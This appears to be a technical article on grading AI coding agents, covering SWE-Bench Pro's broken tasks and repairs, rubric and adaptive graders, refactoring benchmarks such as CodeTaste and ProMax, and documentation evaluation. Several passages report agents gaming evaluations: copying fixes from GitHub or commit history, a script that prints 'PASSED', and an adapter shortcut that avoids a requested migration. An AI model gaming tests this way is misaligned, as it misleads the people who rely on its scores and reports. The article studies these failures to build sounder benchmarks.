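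Memory could account for some of the rest. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that it would otherwise pass only by a lucky guess. An agent with internet access can also look the fix up. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of these results held up with GitHub blocked. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in June for a related reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*: some models had copied the answer from the project's own commit history. (Agents looked up solutions on SWE Atlas too.)

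There are also more innocent explanations. A model might guess a function name from the project's habits or notice two spaces in some nearby code. The reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tasks that an attentive engineer could solve. Without the results for each task, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each explanation contributes.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026 Dan and colleagues, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI that included one of Pro's original creators, released a repaired version of Pro. They discarded 89 of the 731 public tasks and made task-specific repairs to another 391. Some of those 391 had already been fair to the agent. In 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop a script from running all of a project's tests when only a few mattered.

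If the reference solution adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the reviewers required the instruction to state that behaviour, but not how to program it. They corrected instructions and never changed a test to match an instruction. When the tests were at fault, they normally discarded the task. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept it only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

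Small repairs to a task could greatly change how many agents solved it. In one task, the vulnerability scanner Vuls has to list the applications on a Mac. When it can't read an application's name, the tests expect "Sample", but the original instruction led agents to report "Sample.app" or an error message. No agent solved the task until the team added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems they tested then solved it.

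On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%. Faulty tasks seem to have caused many of the failures that had made Pro look difficult. However, models may still have solved some of the tasks by recalling the public fixes, which the repair can't prevent. The team also selected 51 hard tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't separate the top four systems.

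### ExpertCrowd-SWE: grading known solutions first

ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, doesn't use inherited tests. A task author first submits a draft with the exact version of the codebase, the request and a grading plan. A reviewer must approve the draft before the author writes the reference solution and the grader. The author then runs a frontier model on the task five times. If all five runs score zero, the author has to investigate, because a broken grader could be the cause.

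The grader consists of separate criteria, usually about ten, with weights that add up to 1. Most of them test what the program does through its public functions, so the agent can organize the code in its own way. Some criteria are blockers, which cap the score if they fail. A few tasks also have gates, conditions that reduce the score to zero if the agent violates them. With criterion scores $c_i$, weights $w_i$ and a cap $\kappa$,

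$$
\text{score}=
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if a gate fails}\\
\min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails but no gate does}\\
\sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a new feature works perfectly but stops the program from reading old settings files. If reading those files is a criterion with a weight of 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.9. If that criterion is also a blocker with a cap of 0.6, the score falls to 0.6. If the agent also edited the project's own tests, and a gate forbids this, the score is zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has open-source maintainers write its criteria, is stricter and gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking criterion.

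Before using the grader, the task author must test it on solutions whose quality is already known. The reference solution must pass every criterion and score 1. The unchanged codebase must score 0, and so must a version that adds only a comment. These checks catch a grader that fails the reference solution or gives points for doing nothing, but they would not have caught the pylint flaw. The pylint reference solution contains `get_annotation` and the unchanged code does not, so both would have received the right grade.

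Catching that flaw requires a different correct solution. Pigott reports that 35 of the 100 tasks include an alternative valid solution that must pass. Lazy solutions that must score low are included in 42 tasks, and 30 include cheating solutions that must fail, such as ones that edit the tests or handle only the inputs that the tests use. More than half of the tasks have none of these extra checks. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) supplies each of 303 tasks with a known bad patch that breaks a requirement based on a real code review. In Li's experiments, 221 of the 644 agent repairs that passed the functional tests broke such a requirement.

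To limit contamination, the ExpertCrowd-SWE team compared its tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. It keeps 76 of the tasks private. Seven models attempted each task five times:

| Model | Average score (95% interval) | Runs with full marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% |
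| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% |

The gap between the top two models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, is not statistically significant. Opus earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47 to 36), but Astra earned full marks in all five runs on more tasks (15 to 9). Most of the uncertainty in the scores comes from the choice of tasks. Repeating the runs on the same 100 tasks would move a score by less than two points, while using a different set of tasks could move it by about five.

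The team excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, which affected 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini. If very long runs are more often failures, this raises those models' scores slightly. On the hardest task, which involves a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Such uniform scores could mean that the task is very hard, or that it has a missing requirement or a faulty criterion. A senior engineer checked every task, and the checks included trial runs by frontier models. An independent audit of the graders is planned but has not yet been done.

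### Senior SWE-Bench: tests that adapt to the solution

ExpertCrowd-SWE can use short requests because its graders mostly call functions that already have public names. Short requests are harder to use when the agent has to design something new and choose the names. Snorkel AI built Senior SWE-Bench with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, partly to solve this problem. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and half of the tasks are private. Some are requests for features or migrations, written like a quick chat message. Others are descriptions of a bug from the user's point of view, and the agent has to investigate the running program.

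For the feature tasks, grading takes several steps:

1. The agent receives the short message and the codebase, and submits its solution.
2. Pre-written tests check the parts that don't depend on the agent's design.
3. A second agent, the validation agent, reads the solution alongside an expert's specification that the first agent never saw. It writes new tests that fit this particular solution and runs them.
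4. Further checks cover code quality, including unnecessary bulk and whether the code follows the project's habits.

In the pylint case, a validation agent could find the helper function under whatever name the solver had chosen and test that. But two solutions to the same task may then face different tests. The comparison is unfair if the agent catches a fault in one solution and misses the same fault in another, a problem that fixed tests avoid. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens by running the agent repeatedly on solutions already known to be good or bad.

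Snorkel AI reports a basic solve rate, which is the share of runs that pass all the tests, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which is the share that also pass every quality check. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a higher basic rate than GLM-5.2 (44.2% versus 35.8%) but a lower tasteful rate (14.7% versus 17.9%). The highest tasteful rate on an early leaderboard was 24.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8.

Adaptive tests don't address contamination. The tasks come from real pull requests in open-source projects, so the human solutions may be public even when the tasks are private. According to a note on the launch leaderboard, Snorkel AI detected cheating, such as searches on GitHub, and therefore excluded 26 tasks from a score.

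### The case for an audit trail

OpenAI's audits came after companies had used the scores to advertise models and choose products. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director never learns that some tasks may have been in the training data or that others had unstated requirements.

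Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. Each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluator did about leaks, and how uncertain the result is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator should report a second score on that part.

AI companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. OpenAI mentions evidence of memorization next to the SWE-Bench Pro score on its launch page for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic notes on its page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks flagged some problems. But Ganhotra objects that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone who had a model's results could count its passes on the 200 broken tasks, rather than only establish a minimum of 56. Ganhotra would apply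 the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one called Expert-SWE without saying what it contains.

This proposal partly conflicts with keeping tasks private, since a detailed description of a flaw can reveal the task. An evaluator could publish the number of flaws of each type and let an outside auditor see the rest. Audits also go out of date. OpenAI described its 2024 review of SWE-bench Verified, but many of the flaws were found only when stronger models wrote reasonable solutions that the tests rejected. An audit trail therefore needs a date, a version number, and someone to keep it up to date.

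### Checks before release

1. **Trace every test to the task.** For each behaviour that the grader checks, find the sentence in the instruction that asks for it, or the place in the codebase where an engineer would learn of it.
2. **Have someone solve the task blind.** Give the instruction to an engineer who hasn't seen the reference solution or the tests. If a sound solution fails, fix the instruction or drop the task.
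3. **Grade the known extremes.** The reference solution should get full marks, and both the unchanged codebase and a change that only adds a comment should get none.
4. **Grade a different correct solution.** It should also get full marks, even if it uses other names and another structure.
5. **Grade lazy and cheating solutions.** Include one that handles only the obvious case and one that edits the tests or hard-codes their answers.
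6. **Grade the same solution several times.** If the result changes, look for tests that depend on timing, the network or chance.
7. **Run strong models and read their work.** Look at passes as well as failures, and investigate any task on which every model gets nearly the same low score.
8. **Close off the answers.** Remove later versions from the project's history, block the internet apart from the connection to the model, and grade the patch in a fresh copy of the codebase. Dan and colleagues showed why the fresh copy matters: in the original setup, a script that replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" earned full marks.
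9. **Test for memorization.** Search public datasets for similar tasks, ask models to recall the fix from the task's name or a fragment of its text, and keep some tasks private.
10. **Publish the record with the scores.** List the checks, the tasks removed and the known flaws, and give the benchmark a new version number whenever a task or grader changes.

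## Grading a refactoring

A good refactoring doesn't change the program's behaviour, so an agent that did nothing would pass every behaviour test. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) had agents move whole repositories to a different set of technologies. They describe an easy hack in which the agent copies the old implementation into the new version and passes every behaviour test. The benchmark also checks whether the migration happened. A blog post with the same title (2026) reports that only 5.4% of 520 runs by eight frontier models met all the requirements, and that 13 of the 20 tasks had no successful runs.

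Evaluators therefore need two separate checks, one on the program's behaviour and one on its structure.

### Checking that behaviour stays the same

The usual way to check that a refactoring preserves behaviour is to run the project's own tests before and after the change, but these tests miss a fair number of faults. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) measured how many by using differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new code on many generated inputs and compares the results. Across short problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, an average of 21.65% of the refactorings that changed behaviour still passed the existing tests.

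Suppose a refactored function for calculating averages now crashes on an empty list. The tests will catch this only if one of them uses an empty list. More tests don't necessarily help. APPS has far more tests per problem than the other two collections, but its tests missed a slightly higher share of the refactorings that changed the code's behavior, perhaps because many of the tests exercise the same parts of the code.

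*DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a public tool that automates this comparison and needs no existing tests. The tool is easiest to apply to functions with clear inputs and outputs. Generating realistic inputs for a whole web server is much harder. The large benchmarks below all rely on test suites.

### Three kinds of grader

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) includes a task based on the AWS command-line tool. The tool's tests used `mock`, an external package that provides stand-ins for real components, and the developers switched 178 test files to the version built into Python. GPT-5.2, told only to update the test mocking dependencies, left all 178 files unchanged. It instead edited two shared files and added an adapter that redirected the old imports to the built-in version.

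Behaviour tests can't distinguish this shortcut from the real migration as long as the adapter works. Static rules can, because they search the code for particular patterns and would find the old imports. CodeTaste's rules gave the shortcut 3.1%. An LLM judge with a rubric could also find the old imports, and could consider whether an adapter was a sensible temporary measure.

| Grader | What it adds | What it can miss |
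| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Catches changes in behaviour that the tests cover | Old structure left in place |
| Tests and static rules | Catches old patterns that remain and expected new ones that are missing | Good solutions that the rules didn't anticipate |
| Tests and a rubric | Can accept several good designs | Faults that the judge overlooks or misjudges |

### How CodeTaste works

CodeTaste, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, presented at ICML 2026, grades refactorings with tests and static rules. Its 100 tasks come from large refactorings by developers in 87 open-source repositories, in six programming languages. The researchers searched GitHub for changes that touched at least 45 files and had words such as "deduplicate" in their descriptions. The human solutions average 91.5 files and 2,605 changed lines, compared with 1.7 files and 33 lines in SWE-bench. A few huge tasks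 raise the CodeTaste averages, and LogicStar's *CodeTaste* page gives medians of 73 files and 1,515 lines.

Each task comes in two versions. In the Instructed Track, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long. In the Open Track, it gets only a focus area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming", and has to decide what to change. An LLM wrote both versions, and the researchers checked by hand that the short ones didn't give away the answer.

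Each rule is either a removal rule, which describes a pattern that should disappear, or an introduction rule, which describes one that should appear. Both types match the structure of the code and ignore details such as spacing, so two solutions written differently can satisfy the same rule.

A coding agent writes the rules from the task description and the old code, without seeing the human solution. A program then checks each rule against the old code and the human solution. It accepts a removal rule only if the pattern occurs in the old code but not in the human solution, and an introduction rule only if the reverse is true. Unchanged code therefore breaks every accepted rule and scores zero, even though it passes all the tests.

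Suppose a task has $R$ removal rules and $A$ introduction rules. If the agent's patch satisfies $r$ of the first and $a$ of the second, its instruction following rate (IFR) is the share of all rules satisfied, and its alignment score is

$$
\text{alignment}=\text{PASS}\times\text{IFR},\qquad \text{IFR}=\frac{r+a}{R+A}
$$

PASS is 1 if the test suite shows no regression and 0 otherwise. Some tests pass or fail at random, so the researchers run the suite five times on the old code and five times on the human solution. The agent's version must pass at least as many tests as the run with the fewest passes among these ten, and fail no more tests than the run with the most failures.

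For example, a patch that satisfies 54 of 60 removal rules and 10 of 20 introduction rules has an IFR of (54 + 10)/80 = 0.80. Its alignment is 0.80 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The patch lacks half of the intended new patterns, but this lowers its IFR by only 10/80, or 0.125, because there are fewer introduction rules than removal rules. CodeTaste's tasks average 63 removal rules and 18 introduction rules, so the score depends much more on removing old code than on what replaces it.

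Each rule is also pass or fail. An agent fails a removal rule if it leaves one match, even after fixing hundreds of others, and passes an introduction rule with a single match. In a task from the database tool Bytebase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an IFR of 100% after editing 43 files, although the human developer had edited 51. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that this score is inflated.

### CodeTaste results

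Thillen and colleagues tested the Open Track in three modes. In direct mode the agent starts editing straight away. In plan mode it first writes a plan, then carries it out in a fresh session. In the third mode it writes several plans, and an LLM that has seen the full task description picks the one closest to the human refactoring. A real user couldn't do this, because no such description would exist. These are the average alignment scores:

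| Model | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, one plan | Open, best of several plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With detailed instructions, the models differed most in how often they broke the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules, and its patches passed the tests on 43 of the 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 satisfied 89% and passed on 76. In the runs that the researchers examined, GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Sonnet ran search-and-replace commands across many files at once. GPT-5.2 cost $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet. It also reached the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks, so its score might have been higher with a larger budget.

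GPT-5.2 passed the tests more often in the Open Track's direct mode (87%) than with detailed instructions (76%), although its alignment was only about one-ninth as high. It changed about a third as many lines in direct mode, so it had fewer chances to break anything. A grader that used only tests would have wrongly ranked the direct-mode results higher.

Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's Open Track score, from 7.9% to 15.1%, but the 95% intervals are wide (± 4.0 and ± 5.6 points), and MiniMax M2.7 did worse with a plan. With a plan, models made much larger changes, and most broke the tests more often.

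In late November 2026, LogicStar's leaderboard still listed only these five models, so it doesn't show how much better current models are.

### Must a good refactoring match the human one?

There are many good ways to improve a codebase, but the Open Track gives an agent credit only for the one the developers chose. In the Open Track version of the Bytebase task, the whole instruction was "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardized route names in the browser code, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganized the routing on the server and scored 0%. The instruction fit either change, and the score doesn't show whether Sonnet's was any good.

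Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that the Open Track measures agreement with the original refactoring and doesn't count other valid choices. They also don't know how well a person would score. One way to find out would be to give the same short instructions to other engineers who know the projects. If their refactorings also scored about 15%, GPT-5.2 with a plan would already be at human level on this measure.

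Some of the low scores do reflect poor work. When told to improve the organization and naming of Mockito, a Java testing library, both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet spent their direct runs on details such as misspelt class names, whereas the developers had split one large package into five. The adapter in the AWS task was also a way of avoiding the work, regardless of what the developers had done.

Agents do much better when a short instruction makes the intended change clear. For gqlgen, a Go project, the instruction was to modernize type declarations across the codebase, which naturally meant replacing the old notation `interface{}` with the newer `any`. In direct mode, GPT-5.2 satisfied 100% of the rules and Sonnet 93.3%. The Open Track average therefore depends partly on how clearly the instructions indicate the intended change.

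The objection is weaker for the Instructed Track, where the description spells out the change, though some rules are still too narrow. On that track's AWS task, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet satisfied only 81.3% of the rules because they imported `mock` through one of the project's two helper files when the rules required the other. The researchers had used an LLM to filter out introduction rules that enforce arbitrary choices. A human expert checked 30 of the LLM's decisions and considered 15 of the rules too restrictive, but the LLM had kept 5 of those 15.

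The Instructed Track is better evidence of how well an agent carries out a large refactoring, because the Open Track mostly measures how often the agent guesses what the maintainers wanted.

### Letting a judge accept other designs

A rubric can give credit for solutions that differ from the human one. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu et al., 2026) uses one to grade the repair of code smells, which are signs of poor design such as a class that does too many jobs. An agent first adds a smell to clean code from seven popular Python projects while keeping the tests passing. The model under test must then remove the smell, with the original code serving as the reference solution. An LLM judge rates four aspects of the result, including how well the repair removed the smell.

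The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code harness, passed the tests on 93.9% of the 294 tasks but scored only 50.3 out of 100 for removing the smell. Test results and the judge's scores can also rank models differently. In a different harness, GPT-5 Mini passed the tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 (92.9% to 91.2%), but Sonnet scored higher for removing smells (47.9 to 42.4). Lin and colleagues ran each combination only once, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

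The same judge gave the original clean code 96.6 for smell removal, which suggests that it scores good work slightly too low. This result doesn't show whether it scores bad work too high. Lin and colleagues also warn that the judge's preferences can affect the results.

### SWE-Bench ProMax: tests written for the new structure

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the COLM 2026 conference, uses only tests for grading. It has 170 tasks from 70 repositories, in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust. The human solutions change an average of 11.5 files and 262 lines, not counting changes to tests. One of the largest tasks, from NASA's flight software framework F Prime, involves moving 244 files to a new shared set of basic definitions.

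Unchanged code can fail these tests because the developers updated the tests together with the code. One task is to rename motor settings in Betaflight, a flight-control program, and a test that uses the new names won't compile with the old code. But tests like this don't show whether the agent removed the old version, since an agent that keeps both sets of names could still pass.

Shi and colleagues began with 29,782 changes made since January 2025 whose descriptions contained "refactor" but not "bug fix". They kept those for which they could build a working environment. Human experts, with help from LLMs, then discarded small or simple tasks. The experts wrote new instructions and removed tests that required a particular implementation or checked behaviour nobody had asked for. OpenAI had found both faults in SWE-bench Verified.

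Many of the tasks still aren't pure refactorings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 43.5% of them as including a new feature and 41.2% as including a bug fix. In one, the agent has to let PlantUML, a diagramming tool, schedule tasks by the hour instead of by the day, which is new behaviour. An agent can therefore fail a ProMax task even if its refactoring is correct.

The researchers ran six models in two harnesses, with a limit of $10 per task:

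| Model | Resolved with mini-swe-agent | Cost per task | Resolved with OpenHands | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | $0.19 | 41.2% | $3.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | $2.32 | 38.8% | $4.77 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | $0.10 | 36.5% | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | $0.93 | 36.5% | $0.78 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | $0.37 | 32.9% | $0.72 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.5% | $0.60 | 19.4% | $1.49 |

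GPT-5.2 with OpenHands scored highest, at 41.2%. The same model came second to last with the simpler mini-swe-agent, where it may have stopped too early, since it averaged 25 steps per task compared with 115 with OpenHands. The models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

GPT-5.2 resolved 70 tasks with OpenHands and GLM-5 resolved 62, a small difference for a benchmark of this size. The cost difference is much larger. Dividing the cost per task by the resolve rate gives about $8.74 per resolved task for GPT-5.2 and $0.66 for GLM-5.

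Shi and colleagues looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On small tasks, the two models edited about as many files as the human developers had. On larger tasks, they edited too few. 90% of their patches touched about 10 files or fewer, compared with about 20 or fewer for the human solutions. The agents often changed the central files correctly but did not update other code that depended on them. Failed runs took more steps than successful ones, as agents repeatedly made and undid edits.

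Other benchmarks show the same weakness. SmellBench includes a fault called shotgun surgery, in which one conceptual change requires edits in many places. Repairing it involves 5.7 files on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7.

### RefactorBench and SWE-Refactor

RefactorBench, one of two smaller benchmarks that came before CodeTaste and ProMax, has 100 Python tasks from nine repositories, averaging 4.3 files each. Its tests inspect the structure of the code, such as whether a function has moved. According to Thillen and colleagues, the benchmark doesn't run the program to check that its behaviour is unchanged.

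*RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) reports newer RefactorBench scores of up to 89%, which DeepSeek V4 Pro reached with a code search tool. Scores again depended heavily on the instructions. Without the search tool, Qwen3.6 Flash passed 71% of the tasks with full instructions and 44% with vague ones. In about half of the 112 failures the researchers classified, the agent had missed some of the files or left out an import.

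*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) has 1,099 Java refactorings, most of which change a single file. The new code must compile and pass the tests. A program called RefactoringMiner then checks that the code contains the requested type of refactoring, such as moving a method to another class. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.1-Codex, succeeded on 39.4% of the 177 tasks that combine two types of refactoring.

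Compiler feedback seems to help a lot on these combined tasks. Ben Amor and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini succeeded on 15 of 75 tasks when it had one attempt, and on 28 of 33 when it could see the compiler's error messages and try again. The two sets of tasks were different, so the true effect may be smaller or larger.

### Are generated refactorings ready to adopt?

A refactoring can improve one file and break others that use it. In October 2026, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson looked for signs of this in 15 Java projects (*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*). They chose 150 files and had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, refactor each file both with a single prompt and with a workflow that had separate planning and checking steps. This produced 1,455 complete files. The models were told to keep every function that other files used, but they could not edit those files.

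The researchers' software labelled 93.8% of the results as high risk, and only eight met its conditions for low risk. The high-risk label is very broad. Changing the signature of a public function is enough to trigger it, and so is making five or more changes to a file's imports and other dependencies, which a good refactoring could easily do. Of the 65 results with conclusive project tests, 60 passed, and 50 of those 60 had the high-risk label.

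Of the results, 7.3% appeared to break at least one other file because they no longer contained a function that file used. Another check flagged possible changes in behaviour in 19.9%, such as a different way of handling errors. Both figures are rough, because the checks searched the code for text patterns and nobody compiled the results. The extra planning and checking made no significant difference to any of these main measures.

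In a language like Java, compiling the whole project would catch most of the broken references. A benchmark that checks only the edited file would miss them.

### Choosing a grader

The choice of grading method depends mainly on how precisely the task describes the result. If the task is to rename something or replace one package with another, tests and static rules are enough, and the grade will be the same every time. Counting the places the agent changed is better than using all-or-nothing rules. For example, on the AWS task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 test files in direct mode but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules.

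If the refactoring gives other code a new way to call the program, tests can check that the new interface works. The evaluator should add a rule requiring that the old one be removed, unless the task requires the program to support both.

If the agent has to choose the design, a rubric works better. Its criteria should describe what the new structure makes possible, such as adding a payment provider by editing only one file, and leave the names and layout to the agent. They can also cover cleanup. For example, *SWE Atlas* (2026) has criteria for removing old definitions and unused imports. The judge should give low marks to a half-finished refactoring and to a shortcut like the AWS adapter.

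In every case, the evaluator should first check that the tests cover the code the agent will change. A patch that breaks the program should get no credit for its structure, as in CodeTaste. If the score were a plain average of PASS and IFR, the example patch that satisfied 0.80 of the rules would still get 0.40 after failing the tests. It also helps to publish the test results and the structure scores separately, because a low combined score can look like a failure to follow instructions when the main problem is broken tests. In CodeTaste's Instructed Track, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini satisfied 70.4% of the rules but has an alignment of only 34.4%, mainly because it broke the tests on 53 of the 100 tasks.

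## Grading documentation

Tests can't judge most documentation, so an evaluator first has to know who will read a document and why.

### Four documentation jobs

The smallest documentation task is commenting a function. The comment needs to tell a programmer who is about to call the function what it does, what to pass in, what it returns and when it fails. The rubric in *Remember Your Trace* (2026) gives a summary 1 point out of 5 if it only restates the function's name, and 5 if a developer would see at once when and why to use the function.

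Someone reading a README (a project's front page) or a guide wants to get something done with the software. They need to know what it is for, how to install it, which steps to follow and how to tell whether they worked.

An overview of a whole repository should show a developer who is new to the code how the main parts work together and which files to open for a given feature. Even an accurate list of every function wouldn't help them much.

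The last job is keeping existing documents up to date with the code, which means finding the pages that have become wrong, correcting them and leaving the rest alone. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a change at YouTube broke youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, in February 2023. The developers fixed the fault the next day but didn't publish a new stable version, and the README still told users to run an update command that could only fetch the old version. Of the 670 issues that users opened in the next three and a half months, 518 were about this fault.

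### Overlap with a human text

Researchers used to compare a generated comment with a human one, using BLEU, which Chen and colleagues found unreliable for code, or similar measures such as ROUGE and METEOR. BLEU takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the generated text and calculates what share of each length also occurs in the human text ($p_1$ to $p_4$). The score is

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

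where BP is a penalty for being shorter than the human text.

Suppose the human comment is "Returns the average of the values, or None if the list is empty." A generated comment that differs only in saying "zero" instead of "None" is wrong, but it shares 12 of its 13 words with the human comment, 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 6 of 10 four-word sequences, so its BLEU is 0.76. The comment "Computes the mean. An empty list gives None." is correct but scores 0, because no two consecutive words match.

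Another problem is that the human comment may itself be poor, as Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*.

*CoDocBench* (Pai, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2025) uses a related measure for docstring updates. It contains 4,573 cases in which developers changed a function and its docstring together. The model is given the new function and the old docstring, and writes an updated docstring. This counts as correct if it would take fewer edits to turn it into the developers' new docstring than into the old one. The best setup, which used the 2024 model Mixtral 8x22B, got 1,311 of 2,273 test cases right (58%). A docstring can pass this check even if it gives the wrong default value.

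### CodeWikiBench: a rubric for repository overviews

CodeWiki is a program that writes repository overviews. It splits the code into modules, has LLM agents document each module, and then summarizes the results into higher-level pages. Nguyen Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, introduced it together with a benchmark, CodeWikiBench, which covers seven projects in seven languages. Grading takes four steps:

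1. Several language models read the project's official documentation, and each writes a rubric in the form of a tree, with broad topics at the top and specific requirements at the bottom.
2. The researchers' software merges these into one rubric, with 46 to 96 bottom-level requirements per project.
3. Three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT OSS 120B and Kimi K2 Instruct) each decide whether the generated overview meets each requirement.
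4. The software averages the three verdicts and combines them up the tree, using weights for importance.

For example, a requirement that two of the three judges accept scores 0.67. If a topic has two requirements, this one with a weight of 1 and another that all three judges accept with a weight of 3, the topic scores (0.67 + 3)/4 = 0.92.

CodeWiki, running on Claude Sonnet 4, did better on average than DeepWiki, a commercial product:

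| Project | Language | CodeWiki | DeepWiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands | Python | 82.5% | 73.0% |
| ML-Agents | C# | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Wazuh | C | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| Logstash | Java | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Electron | C++ | 42.3% | 44.1% |
| **Average** | | **68.8%** | **64.1%** |

Two open-source alternatives averaged 50.1% and 47.1%. CodeWiki's lead over DeepWiki is less certain because much of it comes from Puppeteer, and the seven differences give a 95% interval of about −2 to +12 points for the average lead.

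The rubrics mainly measure coverage of the topics that the maintainers chose to write about. The judges receive the overview and the rubric but apparently not the code, so they could miss a confident false statement. Nguyen Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that people haven't fully checked the rubrics. In a pilot study, three people each compared the two systems' overviews of three projects and preferred CodeWiki's in seven of nine cases. But CodeWiki had scored higher on all three projects, so the study couldn't show whether people would agree with the judges when DeepWiki scored higher.

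### Running the examples

Some errors show up as soon as someone runs the documented commands. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples of human-written documentation that projects had accepted with such errors. In one, a guide to the build tool Pants, an extra slash made a deployment command fail. Software can also find places where a document's claims don't match the program. METAMON, described in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), does this by combining language models with automated testing.

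Liu and colleagues tried turning documentation into executable tests but dropped the idea as a way of grading. A test could fail because of an older part of the page, the test environment or a mistaken assumption in the test itself. Running examples would also miss the most common faults. In their audit of 1,267 documentation changes written by agents, only 2.5% had an example that wouldn't work, while 45.5% left out something the reader needed to finish the task. (The auditors didn't run every example, so the first figure may be too low.)

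### Giving a reader only the document

A more direct way to grade documentation is to test what a reader can do with it. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWD-Bench, which uses a language model as the reader. Its 4,170 entries come from pull requests to the 12 projects used in SWE-bench. Each entry describes a feature, and the model has to say whether the current version of the software has it, name the files that implement it, and fill in missing details such as parameter names. A search tool supplies the relevant passages of the documentation.

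Wang and colleagues tested 480 entries with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as readers. These are the averages over both readers and three limits on how much documentation they could see:

| Documentation | Feature present? (balanced accuracy) | Files found (F1) | Details exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.7% | 30.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepWiki | 54.1% | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| Written by the developers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.2% |
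| RepoAgent | 64.9% | 68.3% | 28.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%. RepoAgent, which documents each function separately using information from the rest of the repository, did best, but its readers still got fewer than a third of the details right.

The test can also reveal differences that an LLM judge misses. In one case from the code checker pylint, the judge gave both sets of documentation 5 out of 5, but the reader filled in all four missing details with RepoAgent's version and none with the other.

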